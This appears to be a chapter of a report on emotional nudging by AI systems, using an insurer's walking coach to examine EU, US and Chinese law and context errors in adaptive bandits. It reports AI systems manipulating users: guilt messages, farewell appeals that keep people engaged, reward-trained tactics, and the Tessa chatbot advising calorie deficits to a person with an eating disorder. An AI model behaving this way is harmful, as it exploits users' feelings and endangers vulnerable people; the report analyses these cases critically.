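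But emotions can also respond to reasons. Fear of an oncoming lorry alerts us to a real danger faster than a calculation would. Suppose the customer tells the coach that her calf has been swollen and painful since a long flight, and the coach replies, "This could be a blood clot, which can kill. Please call a doctor now." The reply is frightening, but also true and useful. A calm paragraph about how often clots occur might inform her less, because she could read it without realising that it may apply to her tonight. Sunstein's driver Jonathan presumably already knew that phoning at the wheel was dangerous, but he took the danger seriously only after he saw the vivid warnings.

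Unemotional influence can be worse than this. A pre-ticked box exploits inertia without stirring any feeling, and the slanted consent text for the cancer trial was calm in tone but left out the risk of bleeding. A cold tone can also affect people's emotions. In Kirk's trial, 16 percent of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 percent for the other versions.

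A more useful test, drawn from Noggle's account of manipulation, is whether the feeling fits the facts. Guilt towards the coach doesn't, and even a justified fear can be too strong. Suppose a year without walks raises her risk of a heart attack in that year from 1 in 2,000 to 2 in 2,000 (invented figures). "You are doubling your risk" is true, but it may frighten her more than the danger warrants. If the coach gives both figures, she can better judge how worried to be.

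Displayed feelings fail this test more easily than warnings do. When a friend sounds disappointed about a missed walk, that is evidence she had been looking forward to it, but the same tone from the coach shows only that its software selected it.

Emotional influence isn't inherently worse than other kinds of influence, but a system that learns from people's responses is likely to misuse it. If the system is rewarded for how many steps a customer walks, the reward favours whichever feeling gets her walking, whether or not that feeling fits her situation. A warning that frightens her more than her situation warrants will often score higher than a proportionate one.

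### When the feeling sustains the agreement

Steering through emotion complicates consent in a way that a calendar entry doesn't. Suppose the customer agrees to the coach in January and has grown fond of it by March. When the coach asks whether to continue, she says yes partly because she is fond of it, so the system has helped cause the agreement that is supposed to authorise it.

Kirk's trial suggests that a month with a warm version of an AI can increase people's wish for AI companionship, even though they come to find it less engaging and are no healthier for it. A single session had no such effect. Carroll and colleagues asked whose preferences should count when an AI changes people's preferences. When users become attached to an AI, that attachment also influences whether they let it keep changing them.

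Attachment also makes refusal harder. Deleting the app takes as many taps in March as in January, but by March the customer may expect to miss it. A regulator who counted only the taps would overlook this change. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* notes that disruptions to an established companion can leave people with a sense of rejection or loss.

Attachment doesn't automatically cancel consent. A woman who says she wants to go on seeing her best friend says so because she is fond of her, and nobody discounts her answer for that reason. Similarly, a customer whose back pain has gone may be fond of the coach for good reason. But affection for a friend usually reflects what the friendship has given a person, while in Kirk's trial the sadness at parting increased as the sense of being understood declined. A company can also test versions of an AI coach on thousands of people to see which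 they would miss most, and friends aren't selected this way.

It is better to ask the customer when the feeling is weak, because the coach isn't producing her answer at that moment. Her answer could still be wrong. People in one emotional state tend to misjudge what they will want in another, which the economist George Loewenstein calls the "hot-cold empathy gap." This affects calm people too, so when she is calm she may underestimate how much the coach helps on a lonely evening.

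Sadness in the trial rose as people were about to lose access, so answers given on the last day before a pause would reflect attachment near its peak. The insurer should ask at the end of the two silent weeks instead.

### A coach that sounds disappointed

The guilt message, "You skipped our walk again. I was counting on you", shows what this would require of the insurer.

The customer should agree to an emotional tone before the coach uses it, and at a time when she hasn't just missed a walk. The insurer could show her sample messages in a plain, a cheerful and a stern voice and let her pick one for three months. Some people like a strict trainer, and a stern voice that she chose is closer to acting than to manipulation. Even so, the coach shouldn't tell her that it was counting on her, because that implies she has let someone down when she hasn't. It could instead say "You planned three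 walks this week and took one", which is true and can sound just as stern.

When she says goodbye, mutes the coach or cancels it, the coach should not appeal to her to stay. "Okay, no messages until Monday" is enough. It should avoid hints of something left unsaid as well as sadness and pleading, since curiosity kept people longest and did the company the least harm. The coach may still give her facts she needs to decide, such as that deleting the app will erase her records. It should also offer help if her goodbye suggests that she might harm herself.

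The insurer can test this much as De Freitas and colleagues did, by simulating farewells before each release. If none of *n* independent test replies contains an appeal, the insurer can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. With 200 farewells, that limit is 1.5 percent, or up to 150 appeals a day if 10,000 customers say goodbye daily. With 3,000 farewells, it falls to 0.1 percent, or up to 10 a day.

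Inferring her emotions needs separate permission, because agreeing to share her step count doesn't mean agreeing to have software estimate her mood. She should be able to refuse without losing access to the coach. A refusal must also cover indirect ways of inferring her emotions, or the coach could still learn that she gives in late at night. The insurer can prevent this by fixing the hours for messages and keeping her conversations out of the software that times them. If she gives permission, the coach should use her mood only to soften a request or drop it. When she writes that she has had an awful day, it can answer kindly, but it must not record that she is more likely to agree to requests on such days.

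Permission doesn't cover attachment well, because attachment grows over months of individually harmless messages. The simplest precaution is to make the plain voice the default. The insurer would probably lose little, since participants in Kirk's trial found the cold versions just as helpful as the warm ones and liked them better as the weeks passed. IEEE published guidance on emulated empathy in June 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Intimate functionality a phrase defining the next year of AI regulation*. For customers who already have a warm coach, the insurer should announce the change and make it gradually, because a sudden change can hurt people who have come to rely on the coach.

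## What the law and technical standards allow

The precautions suggested for the coach's tone are ethical advice, and EU law so far requires the insurer to take few of them. The EU bans manipulation by AI systems only when it risks serious harm, and the broader consumer rules it proposed in November 2026 are not yet law. American and Chinese rules on emotional AI deal mainly with companion chatbots, and technical standards are voluntary.

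### Manipulation under the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists practices that have been illegal since February 2, 2025. A violation can cost a company up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), applies only if several conditions hold together, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out as follows:

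1. A company puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. This covers the software company that built the coach as well as the insurer.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The technique aims to distort someone's behaviour materially, or has that effect. It must appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision, and she must decide something that she wouldn't have decided otherwise.
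4. Her behaviour causes significant harm to her or to other people, or is reasonably likely to.
5. There is a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

The European Commission published guidelines on these conditions in February 2025. Subliminal techniques include images shown too briefly to notice. Manipulative techniques exploit cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or circumstances that make a person easier to influence. The ban also applies when people notice the technique but can't resist it, so it could cover an open guilt trip. This makes it broader than the definition of manipulation as hidden influence.

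Under the guidelines, the word "purposefully" does not require intent, though it seems to. The Commission's original proposal covered only systems meant to change behaviour, and the final text added systems that have this effect. A company can still defend itself if the manipulation was incidental and the company had taken appropriate steps to prevent it. This is a sensible rule for systems that learn. If the coach learns by itself that guilt gets people walking, the insurer can't defend itself just by showing that nobody planned this. It would also have to show that it had looked for such tactics and tried to stop them.

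The guidelines draw on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law on how businesses treat consumers, to interpret "material distortion". Under the directive, a practice can be unfair if it is likely to sway an average consumer, even without proof that it did. This standard suits personalised messages poorly, because a line like "Your daughter needs a healthy mother" might have no effect on most people but reliably sway the one customer the coach selected it for.

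Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether small effects add up. But the effect on each individual must be significant. Suppose the coach's streaks lead 100,000 customers to each spend ten more minutes a week than they want to (invented figures). Together they lose almost 17,000 hours a week, yet none has suffered the significant harm the ban requires.

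The guidelines contrast manipulation with "lawful persuasion". A system may appeal to emotions if it is transparent and gives accurate information, so the coach may tell a customer with a swollen calf that a blood clot can kill. The guidelines also allow a music service to detect a listener's mood and recommend songs to match, as long as it doesn't recommend too many depressing ones. Companies can show they have stayed within the limits by giving users real control, complying with other laws and following industry standards.

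A message that doesn't qualify as lawful persuasion can still be legal. For example, "I was counting on you" is inaccurate when nobody was counting on the woman who receives it. But if its only effect is that a healthy woman takes a walk she didn't want, the ban doesn't apply because the condition of significant harm isn't met.

### Exploiting people's vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Commission's examples include a toy that keeps children playing by setting them ever riskier challenges and a therapy chatbot that gets people with cognitive disabilities to buy expensive medical products. Another is an algorithm that targets advertisements for predatory loans at people in poor postcodes. The ban again requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but a risk acceptable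 for adults may be unacceptable for children.

The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers those connected with a person's age, disability or circumstances. It doesn't list loneliness, grief or exhaustion. A companion app that exploits an adult's loneliness when she says goodbye could break the general ban on manipulation, but the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities wouldn't protect her unless her loneliness was connected with one of the listed factors. This omission matters because a learning system may detect weaknesses outside the legal categories, such as one customer giving in when she is tired and another when he has argued with his wife.

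Data protection law fills part of the gap. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to treat people fairly when they use personal data, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that European data protection authorities count dark patterns and some nudging as violations. But the authorities are concerned with steering that leads people to give up their privacy. The rule would therefore help a customer if the coach pestered her for her location, but would be less help if it pestered her to walk.

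### Emotion recognition

The AI Act has separate rules for emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or physical behaviour. Under the Commission's guidelines, how someone types counts as biometric data, but what they write does not. The rules therefore apply if the coach infers that its user is low from the rhythm of her typing, but not if it infers this from the sentence "I've had an awful day".

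Since February 2025, the Act has banned emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer who gave the coach to its staff couldn't let it judge their moods from their voices, even to support their general wellbeing, which the guidelines don't accept as a medical reason. Elsewhere emotion recognition is legal but counts as high-risk. Since August 2, 2026, companies that use it have had to inform the people affected. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the heavier duties for such systems, including risk management and human oversight, to December 2, 2027.

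The distinction makes sense for cameras and microphones, which can pick up signals that people don't choose to send. It fits chatbots badly, because a customer's words usually reveal more about her mood than her typing speed does, and a coach that relies on her words avoids all of these duties.

### Wordings on each side of the line

In *Reaching the last mile?*, Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026) examined how the wording and design of a chatbot for stroke survivors affect its legal status in the EU. Two human–computer interaction researchers made the first assessment, and four legal scholars reviewed it until everyone agreed. For each of six principles, the team wrote one message it considers a nudge and one it considers manipulation.

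| Principle | Manipulation | Nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | "Start your hand exercises now or your recovery will fail." | "It's time for your hand exercises, would you like to start now or later?" |
| Transparency | "You should do your exercises now." | "Based on your rehab plan, it's time for your daily hand exercises." |
| Truthfulness | "90% of patients like you never skip their exercise." (invented figure) | A reminder that today's questionnaire will help to track recovery |
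| Proportion | "Taking your medication ensures you will never have another stroke." | "Taking your medication supports your recovery." |
| Vulnerability | "If you skip exercises, you are failing your family." | "If you're feeling tired, you could try a shorter version of your exercises today." |
| The user's goals | "You should be walking 10,000 steps a day, get going." | "You set a goal of walking daily, want to go now?" |

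These pairs are useful to anyone who writes messages for a coach, but they make the AI Act look stricter than it is. The team's heading for them suggests that the manipulative versions would be banned, although its summary of Article 5 includes the requirement that significant harm be likely. "You should do your exercises now" is merely curt. The promise that medication rules out another stroke is a much stronger candidate for a ban, because a patient who believes it might ignore the symptoms of one. "You are failing your family" could also seriously harm someone already depressed after a stroke. Marsfeldt and colleagues warn against using their analysis as a guide to compliance.

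Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, whatever technology it uses. A chatbot's message that "Taking a daily walk can improve overall well-being" is ordinary wellness advice in an app anyone can download, but it may be therapy when a hospital gives the chatbot to stroke survivors to help them move again. Advice that draws on a person's known health condition is also likely to make the software a medical device. If the software supports decisions about treatment, its maker needs clinical evidence, a quality management system and an outside review, and the software is automatically high-risk under the AI Act.

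"Rest your knee today" carries more regulatory risk for the insurer than "Keep your streak" because it applies medical knowledge to a customer's injury, even though it is the better message for her. Referring people to a doctor doesn't by itself make software a medical device, so the coach could have a fixed reply that tells anyone who mentions an injury to stop exercising and get medical advice. That would be better than making the coach ignore everything she tells it about her knee, which the insurer might be tempted to do to avoid the risk.

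### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Making your online experience fairer* (2026) announced a broader set of rules, the proposed Digital Fairness Act (COM(2026) 1100), on November 11, 2026. The Act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states, and add a chapter on digital practices. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The prohibition doesn't require significant harm. It would apply to every business with an online interface, whereas the similar rule in the EU's Digital Services Act applies only to online platforms.

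A blacklist would name ten designs that are unfair in all circumstances, so that regulators needn't prove harm case by case. In a leaked draft that the Chinese news service Cailian Press (2026) described the day before publication, these were:

- making a service much harder to cancel than to join
- hiding prices or the terms of automatic renewal
- falsely suggesting that the user has no choice
- making false or unqualified claims about how scarce or popular a product is
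- stressing scarcity again and again during checkout
- ticking boxes in advance that add products or raise the quantity
- presenting a refusal as the wrong choice
- repeatedly asking the user to change a decision
- using confusing double negatives
- faking notifications that someone has contacted the user

The walking coach could easily break two of these rules, by treating a skipped walk as the wrong choice and by asking again after a refusal. It is less clear that a chatbot's sentences count as the design of an interface, since the wording seems to be written for buttons and menus. But Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that another clause of the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". A free coach that pressures a customer into staying would therefore influence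 an economic decision even though she buys nothing.

#### An off switch for addictive features

Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) observe in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the term "addictive design" appears for the first time in the operative part of EU legislation in the proposed Digital Fairness Act and in the KIDS Act, a separate proposal on children. Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and certain interactions with AI. According to Cailian Press, the draft described these as interactions in which an AI system simulates a personal relationship to keep people engaged. Adults would have the right to switch off the features covered by the article.

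Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that this leaves the work to users, and expects the switches to become as tiresome as cookie banners. The Commission considered making companies turn the features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. In its own consultation, 58 percent of those who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in.

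That figure leaves out people who wanted no EU action, so it doesn't establish what the public wants. The power of defaults is a better argument for the critics, especially because someone who uses an app compulsively may be the least likely to look for the switch. An off switch still lets a customer get rid of the coach's streaks without deleting the app, but it mostly helps people who have already noticed the problem.

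Domínguez de Olazábal also worries that companies might use the off switch to defend features that are unlawful anyway. Parliament could prevent this by adding a sentence saying that an off switch doesn't excuse manipulation.

#### Personalisation and paid agents

The proposal is weaker on personalisation. It would ban advertising based on sensitive data, such as health records, or on profiles of people the trader knows to be minors. It would also ban personalised prices likely to harm minors or vulnerable people. The Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment would have banned personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities in general, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found no such ban in the proposal's article on advertising.

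The definition of vulnerability would change too. Besides age and disability, it would include any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable, but the threshold is high. Domínguez de Olazábal notes that exhaustion or loneliness can change how people respond to commercial pressure. Ordinary loneliness, however, may not be grave enough to count.

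The strictest rule concerns AI agents that conclude contracts for consumers. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a user could let her agent buy things without asking her. But if the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has any other conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent must disclose this and get her confirmation, even if she has let it buy without asking. This resembles the loyalty that Lange demands of AI developers. The rule would not apply to an Etsy seller who sways the agent through the wording of a listing, since no money goes to the provider. It also would not cover the walking coach, which gives advice but concludes no contracts.

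#### What happens next

The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force, so they can't bind anyone before the end of 2027. After that, the Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover for certain cross-border violations.

Objections come from both directions. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) quotes critics who say the Commission "chose to bow to the tech bros". Cailian Press reports that the German government doubts a new regulation is necessary and would rather amend existing directives. The Commission estimates that the rules would prevent 13.7 billion euros of harm to consumers each year, about twenty times the 678 million euros a year that compliance would cost businesses. The benefits include the value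 of people's lost time, so this approach could count the thousands of hours lost to the coach's streaks, which the AI Act's ban on manipulation does not take into account.

### Children and companion chatbots in the EU

The Commission proposed the KIDS Act on September 17, 2026. Article 14 would require AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Roeingh imagines a chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed her and promises always to be there. Each message seems harmless on its own, so a regulator has to judge them together.

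That is the right thing to regulate, but providers would have to predict when attachment will turn into dependency, and nobody has defined the point at which it does. The same design may affect a ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old quite differently. Roeingh also points out that the article doesn't expressly cover how companies train their models, though training produces much of the agreeable, human-like behaviour.

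The proposal's rule on memory is easier to enforce. A chatbot couldn't use what a minor told it in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. The exception is necessary because a chatbot could otherwise miss the danger to a child who had told it about suicidal thoughts the day before. If the insurer extended its coach to a customer's nine-year-old daughter, the rule would stop the coach from learning over several months which remarks get her to walk.

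### American and Chinese rules on companion chatbots

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled. They must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An early version of the bill would also have required operators to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards that encourage engagement, but legislators removed this requirement.

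New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, extends the reminders to adults. Operators must tell users at the start that they aren't communicating with a human, and again at least every three hours if the conversation continues. Neither the California nor the New York reminder would do much about the farewell tactics in companion apps, because those tactics take effect within a minute or two and the participants who answered them already knew they were talking to software.

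In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on human-like AI services for comment. The draft prohibits "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions, and it bars providers from making dependence or the replacement of human contact a design goal. After two hours of continuous use, a pop-up must suggest a break. Emotional companionship services must also make it easy to leave and may not obstruct users who want to. This last rule comes closest to addressing the problem with farewells, though a regulator would still have to decide whether "You're leaving already?" counts as obstruction. Because the Chinese state also controls what chatbots may say about politics, other countries may want to copy the rule on leaving without copying the rest.

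The California law probably wouldn't cover a plain walking coach, because the coach is meant for exercise rather than company. It might cover a warm coach that remembers a customer's worries and chats with her every evening, so the insurer has a legal as well as an ethical reason to keep the voice plain.

### Technical standards

Standards could turn general duties into requirements that engineers can check. The most relevant one, IEEE P7008, concerns ethically driven nudging by robots and other autonomous systems. IEEE began work on it in 2017, and it was still a draft in August 2026, though some online directories wrongly list it as published. A company that advertises compliance with P7008 is referring to a draft, so customers have reason to ask which version it used and who checked its compliance.

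IEEE 7014-2024 is a standard on the ethics of emulated empathy, which covers systems that detect or simulate emotion. IEEE 7014.1-2026 adds recommendations for general-purpose AI that people use as a partner or companion. Both apply more to an AI coach that simulates disappointment than to one that only sends calendar entries.

Technical standards bind nobody unless a law or contract refers to them. They can still affect a legal case, because the Commission's guidelines count industry standards among the measures that help a company avoid breaking the ban on manipulation. An insurer that tested its AI coach against IEEE 7014 would have some evidence that it took precautions, but no proof that its messages are acceptable, since a company can thoroughly document its decision to use a tone that makes users feel guilty and still use it.

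### What the walking coach may legally do

The table applies the EU rules to messages and tactics from earlier examples. Its verdicts are estimates because courts have not yet settled most of these questions.

| What the coach does | AI Act, in force | Digital Fairness Act, if adopted as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reminds her of a walk she planned and explains why | Legal | Legal |
| Writes "I was counting on you" | Legal unless significant harm is likely | Probably needs an off switch, and a ban is possible |
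| Sends requests late, when she is lonely and gives in | Legal unless significant harm is likely | Unclear |
| Shows 6,500 steps when she has walked 5,000 | Legal unless significant harm is likely | Probably illegal |
| Urges her to keep her streak despite an injured knee | Possibly illegal | Needs an off switch, and may be illegal anyway |
| Suggests a short walk when rest would be better for her | Legal | Probably legal if the insurer discloses its interest |

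The streak is the strongest case under the AI Act. It exploits her reluctance to lose what she has built up, gets her to walk when she would have rested, and could permanently damage her knee. If the coach's records include the injury, the insurer can hardly call the result unforeseeable. But if her knee only aches for two days, the harm is probably too small to qualify. The false step count can be challenged without the new law, because the existing directive prohibits misleading consumers in ways that could affect their decisions.

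The guilt message and the late-night requests remain legal in most cases, although both fail the ethical tests for emotional steering. A ban backed by fines of up to 7 percent of turnover needs a clear limit, or companies might abandon harmless reminders for fear of breaking it. That is a reasonable argument for a high threshold for the heaviest penalties, but it doesn't rule out a lighter rule. Consumer law could prohibit false expressions of disappointment and punish them with smaller fines than a scheme to ruin someone's health.

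The suggestion of a short walk is the hardest to regulate, because the walk does the customer some good and the message contains nothing false. Once the insurer has disclosed that it gains when she walks, neither law clearly requires it to recommend rest. She could rely only on her contract, and only if the insurer promised in it to put her interests first.

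## When the system misreads the situation

A context error happens when a system misreads the circumstances and so nudges the wrong person or nudges at the wrong moment. It can happen without anyone intending it. An insurer can obey the law, ask for consent properly and pick a goal the customer shares, but its AI walking coach may still prompt her to walk on a broken ankle. The coach relies on sensors and records that capture very little of her day.

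### How an adaptive coach picks a message

Adaptive nudging systems often learn with a contextual bandit, an algorithm that makes one decision at a time. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, because a gambler has to find out which machine pays best while playing them. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes HeartSteps, a research app that uses this method to send walking suggestions. A coach built like HeartSteps would go through five steps and could lose context at each.

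1. It records the features of the moment, such as the time, the place, the weather and recent activity. Anything without a sensor is missing, including a sore knee or a funeral that afternoon.
2. It predicts the reward for each message it could send, and for silence, from what happened in similar moments. If it mistakes the physiotherapist's practice for the gym next door, it uses the wrong moments.
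3. It usually chooses the option with the highest prediction, but sometimes picks another to find out how well that works. Some messages therefore go out although the software expects them to do badly.
4. It measures the reward, such as the steps she takes in the next 30 minutes. Pain doesn't count.
5. It updates its predictions. If she limps round the block, it records a success and becomes more likely to send the same message again.

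The software estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the average reward that follows message *a* in situation *s*. A sore knee can be missing from *s*, from the reward or from both, and if it is missing from both, fixing only one doesn't help. Suppose her knee hurts on one day in ten, and a lunchtime message adds 600 steps on a pain-free day and 200 on a painful one (all figures invented). A coach that can't tell the days apart predicts 0.9 × 600 + 0.1 × 200 = 560 extra steps and sends the message every day. If she tells it about her knee, it predicts 200 extra steps on painful days. That is still more than the zero it would get by sending nothing, so it still sends the message.

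Suppose instead that she reports pain only in the evening, and the developers subtract 500 points for it. At noon the coach still can't detect which kind of day it is, so it predicts 0.9 × 600 + 0.1 × (200 − 500) = 510 and keeps sending messages. It stays silent on bad days only if it has data on the knee at noon and the reward also subtracts points for the pain.

A plain contextual bandit also treats each decision as if it had no effect on the next situation, so it can't connect Monday's walk with Tuesday's swelling. The HeartSteps team partly corrected for this by adding an estimate of later effects to the reward. They calculated the estimate from their first trial, whose participants were healthy but sedentary, then used it for people with raised blood pressure. Gazi and colleagues accept that such shortcuts probably introduced bias, but a single user provides too little data for a richer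 model. The first trial allowed five messages a day for 42 days, or 210 decisions per person. If a user's knee hurt on one day in ten, only about 21 of those decisions would fall on painful days.

A nudging system therefore normally lacks some relevant information about the user's situation. *Action Centered Contextual Bandits* (2017), which reanalyses HeartSteps data, reports that the link between the recorded situation and the reward shifted strongly over time, and attributes this to unobserved variables. It estimates that its adaptive method would raise step counts by 3.9 percent over the trial's random schedule, a modest gain to weigh against the errors.

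*Online learning in bandits with predicted context* (2023) mentions that the HeartSteps app should send no walking suggestions while a participant is driving. It is sensible for the team to set this rule in advance, because the algorithm would otherwise have to learn it by sending suggestions to people who are driving.

### The wrong person

Advice to eat less or move more suits many people but can harm someone with an eating disorder. The best-known case is Tessa, a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American non-profit, offered on its website. Researchers had built it to give only prewritten replies, but in 2022 Cass, the company that ran it, added a feature that generated new answers. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Sharon Maxwell, a consultant with a long history of eating disorders, asked Tessa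 in May 2023 how it supported people like her. It soon recommended that she lose one to two pounds a week and keep to a calorie deficit. NEDA took Tessa down less than a day after receiving her screenshots.

Anyone who consults an eating disorder charity may well be at risk, so Tessa could have avoided this without a sophisticated detector. NEDA had that information, but the new feature didn't use it. NEDA says Cass never told it about the change, while Cass says the contract covered it. NEDA's chief executive told Gizmodo that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa and that NEDA had not seen such advice before. But in October 2022 the head of another eating disorder organisation had complained that Tessa was telling her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with healthy ones. Cass says this wording was prewritten, which would mean that fixed messages don't guarantee safety either, but the researcher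 who had led the design denies that her team wrote it.

In 2017, Google made an error closer to the walking coach's. When someone looked up a short drive on an iPhone, Google Maps suggested walking instead and showed the calories this would burn, converted into mini cupcakes. *Google Maps Drops Calorie-Counting Feature After Twitter Backlash* (Hannam, 2017) reports complaints that the feature could shame or trigger people with eating disorders and that users couldn't turn it off. Google soon dropped it. The complaints don't establish that anyone was harmed, but Google could have suggested the walk without the cupcakes and lost very little.

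In *People ask AI chatbots for diet advice* (December 2026), Chatterjee and Rascoe reported that chatbots' advice could make eating disorders worse. Wang, Chu and colleagues tested this in *Safer for Whom?* (2026), using 97 real questions from an online eating disorder forum. They put each question to three open-weight models (which anyone can download), first on its own and then with short invented profiles of the user. Another model graded the answers for seven kinds of risk, such as encouraging disordered behaviour or helping to hide symptoms.

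High-risk answers were about twice as common when the models were given only the question, even though many questions contained the forum's own jargon. Profiles that mentioned an eating disorder raised safety scores by 10 to 14 points out of 100. The models could evidently give safer answers, but often only if the user disclosed the disorder. Relying on disclosure is a poor safeguard because people may not recognise the illness in themselves or may want to hide it.

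The models also treated people differently by body size. Answers to the same question scored about 15 points safer in two models, and 25 points safer in the third, when the user's profile had a low body mass index. Gaps by race and gender were generally below 5 points. Wang and colleagues think this reflects a stereotype that eating disorders affect thin white women. Some of the extra caution with thin users may be justified, since the profiles also included a goal weight and losing more from a low weight is especially dangerous. But the questions came from a forum for people with eating disorders, so caution was appropriate at every size. The answers may also be riskier than the scores suggest. A clinician who checked a sample rated the risk higher than the grading model did in 18 percent of cases and lower in 7 percent.

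Some evidence counts against denying all digital help to people at risk of eating disorders. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, summarises a trial by Heinz and colleagues in which a chatbot reduced symptoms more than a waiting list did, in a group that included people at elevated risk of eating disorders. However, a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat. The evidence on tracking apps is mixed. Wallace (2025), in *A systematic search and review*, cites surveys in which almost three quarters of women with eating disorders thought that the calorie counter MyFitnessPal had contributed to their illness, and an experiment that found no causal effect.

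Some errors can be caught without knowing anything about the user. Sheen, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Living well?*, examined 13,799 negative posts about five fitness apps and found many complaints about goals set by algorithms. One user, quoted in The Independent, would have had to eat minus 700 calories a day to reach a target weight. A one-line check would have caught that error, though we can't tell from negative posts alone how common such errors are.

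### The wrong moment

Jonathan Hall and Joshua Madsen measured the effect of a badly timed nudge using Texas road signs, with no AI involved. From August 2012, the state used electronic highway signs to display the year's road deaths during one week of each month, with messages such as "1,669 deaths this year on Texas roads". They compared crashes in those weeks with crashes in the rest of the month, on the same stretches of road and at the same hour and weekday. They also compared the results with the years before the campaign.

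The Cato Institute research brief *Can behavioral interventions be too salient?* examines a Texas campaign that displayed road death counts on highway signs. During campaign weeks, there were 1.35 percent more crashes over the ten kilometres after a sign, with no such increase on the stretches before it. The signs often carried other messages in those weeks, so the effect of actually displaying the death count was larger, at 4.5 percent. By a rough calculation, the messages caused 2,600 additional crashes and 16 deaths a year in Texas.

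Madsen and Hall argue in *The Dark Side of Nudges* (2022) that the numbers distract drivers just when they should watch the road. Consistent with this, the harm was greater on complex roads and when the number was high, and crashes between vehicles increased while single-vehicle crashes did not. On simple roads, or when the number was low, the message seemed to help.

The same true message can protect one driver and endanger another a few miles on. The walking coach could make this error by buzzing while the customer crosses a busy street. Its reward wouldn't reflect the danger, because a customer who is nearly hit by a van still takes her steps. The study also supports reading context well, since a sign that went blank near busy junctions would probably do better than one that didn't. But an adaptive sign could hardly learn this from the crashes near it, which are so rare that Hall and Madsen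 needed eight years of records from the whole state.

### The wrong feeling

A coach that estimates moods can misread those too. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review of research on facial expressions, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded that people scowl in only a minority of the moments when they are angry, and that they also scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating. A coach that relies on scowls to detect anger will therefore miss most anger and sometimes detect it in people who aren't angry.

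Cultural differences make misreading more likely. IEEE's 2017 draft warns that facial expressions may not be universal and that a system trained on data from one culture may not suit another. A thumbs-up is an insult in some countries, and small talk that seems friendly in one place seems insincere in another. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026), a review of current methods, still cautions that the same facial behaviour can mean different things depending on speech, setting and cultural background.

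AI systems also struggle to read emotions from voices and words. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested models that had learned emotions from outside listeners' ratings. In recordings of natural speech, a speech model agreed fairly well with listeners about how calm or excited the speakers were (0.48, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect), but hardly at all with the speakers themselves (0.03). Models agreed more with speakers about whether they felt good or bad, at about 0.3. Agreement was higher in acted conversations, which speakers rated after watching themselves.

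The human listeners had the same trouble. For natural speech, agreement between their ratings and the speakers' own was −0.04 for excitement and 0.30 for pleasantness, so training on more listeners' ratings is unlikely to fix the models. An operator that buys emotion recognition should ask whether the advertised accuracy was measured against listeners' ratings or speakers' own, because a system can match a panel of listeners well and still be wrong about the customer.

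Agreement on pleasantness rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when people talked about something that mattered to them personally, though a language model decided which recordings met that description. It fell to almost zero in natural speech when little was at stake. So the coach may recognise that a customer is distressed about her father's illness, but it can't tell from a remark like "Fine, thanks" whether she is cheerful or exhausted, and most of its daily decisions depend on such remarks.

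### The wrong scale

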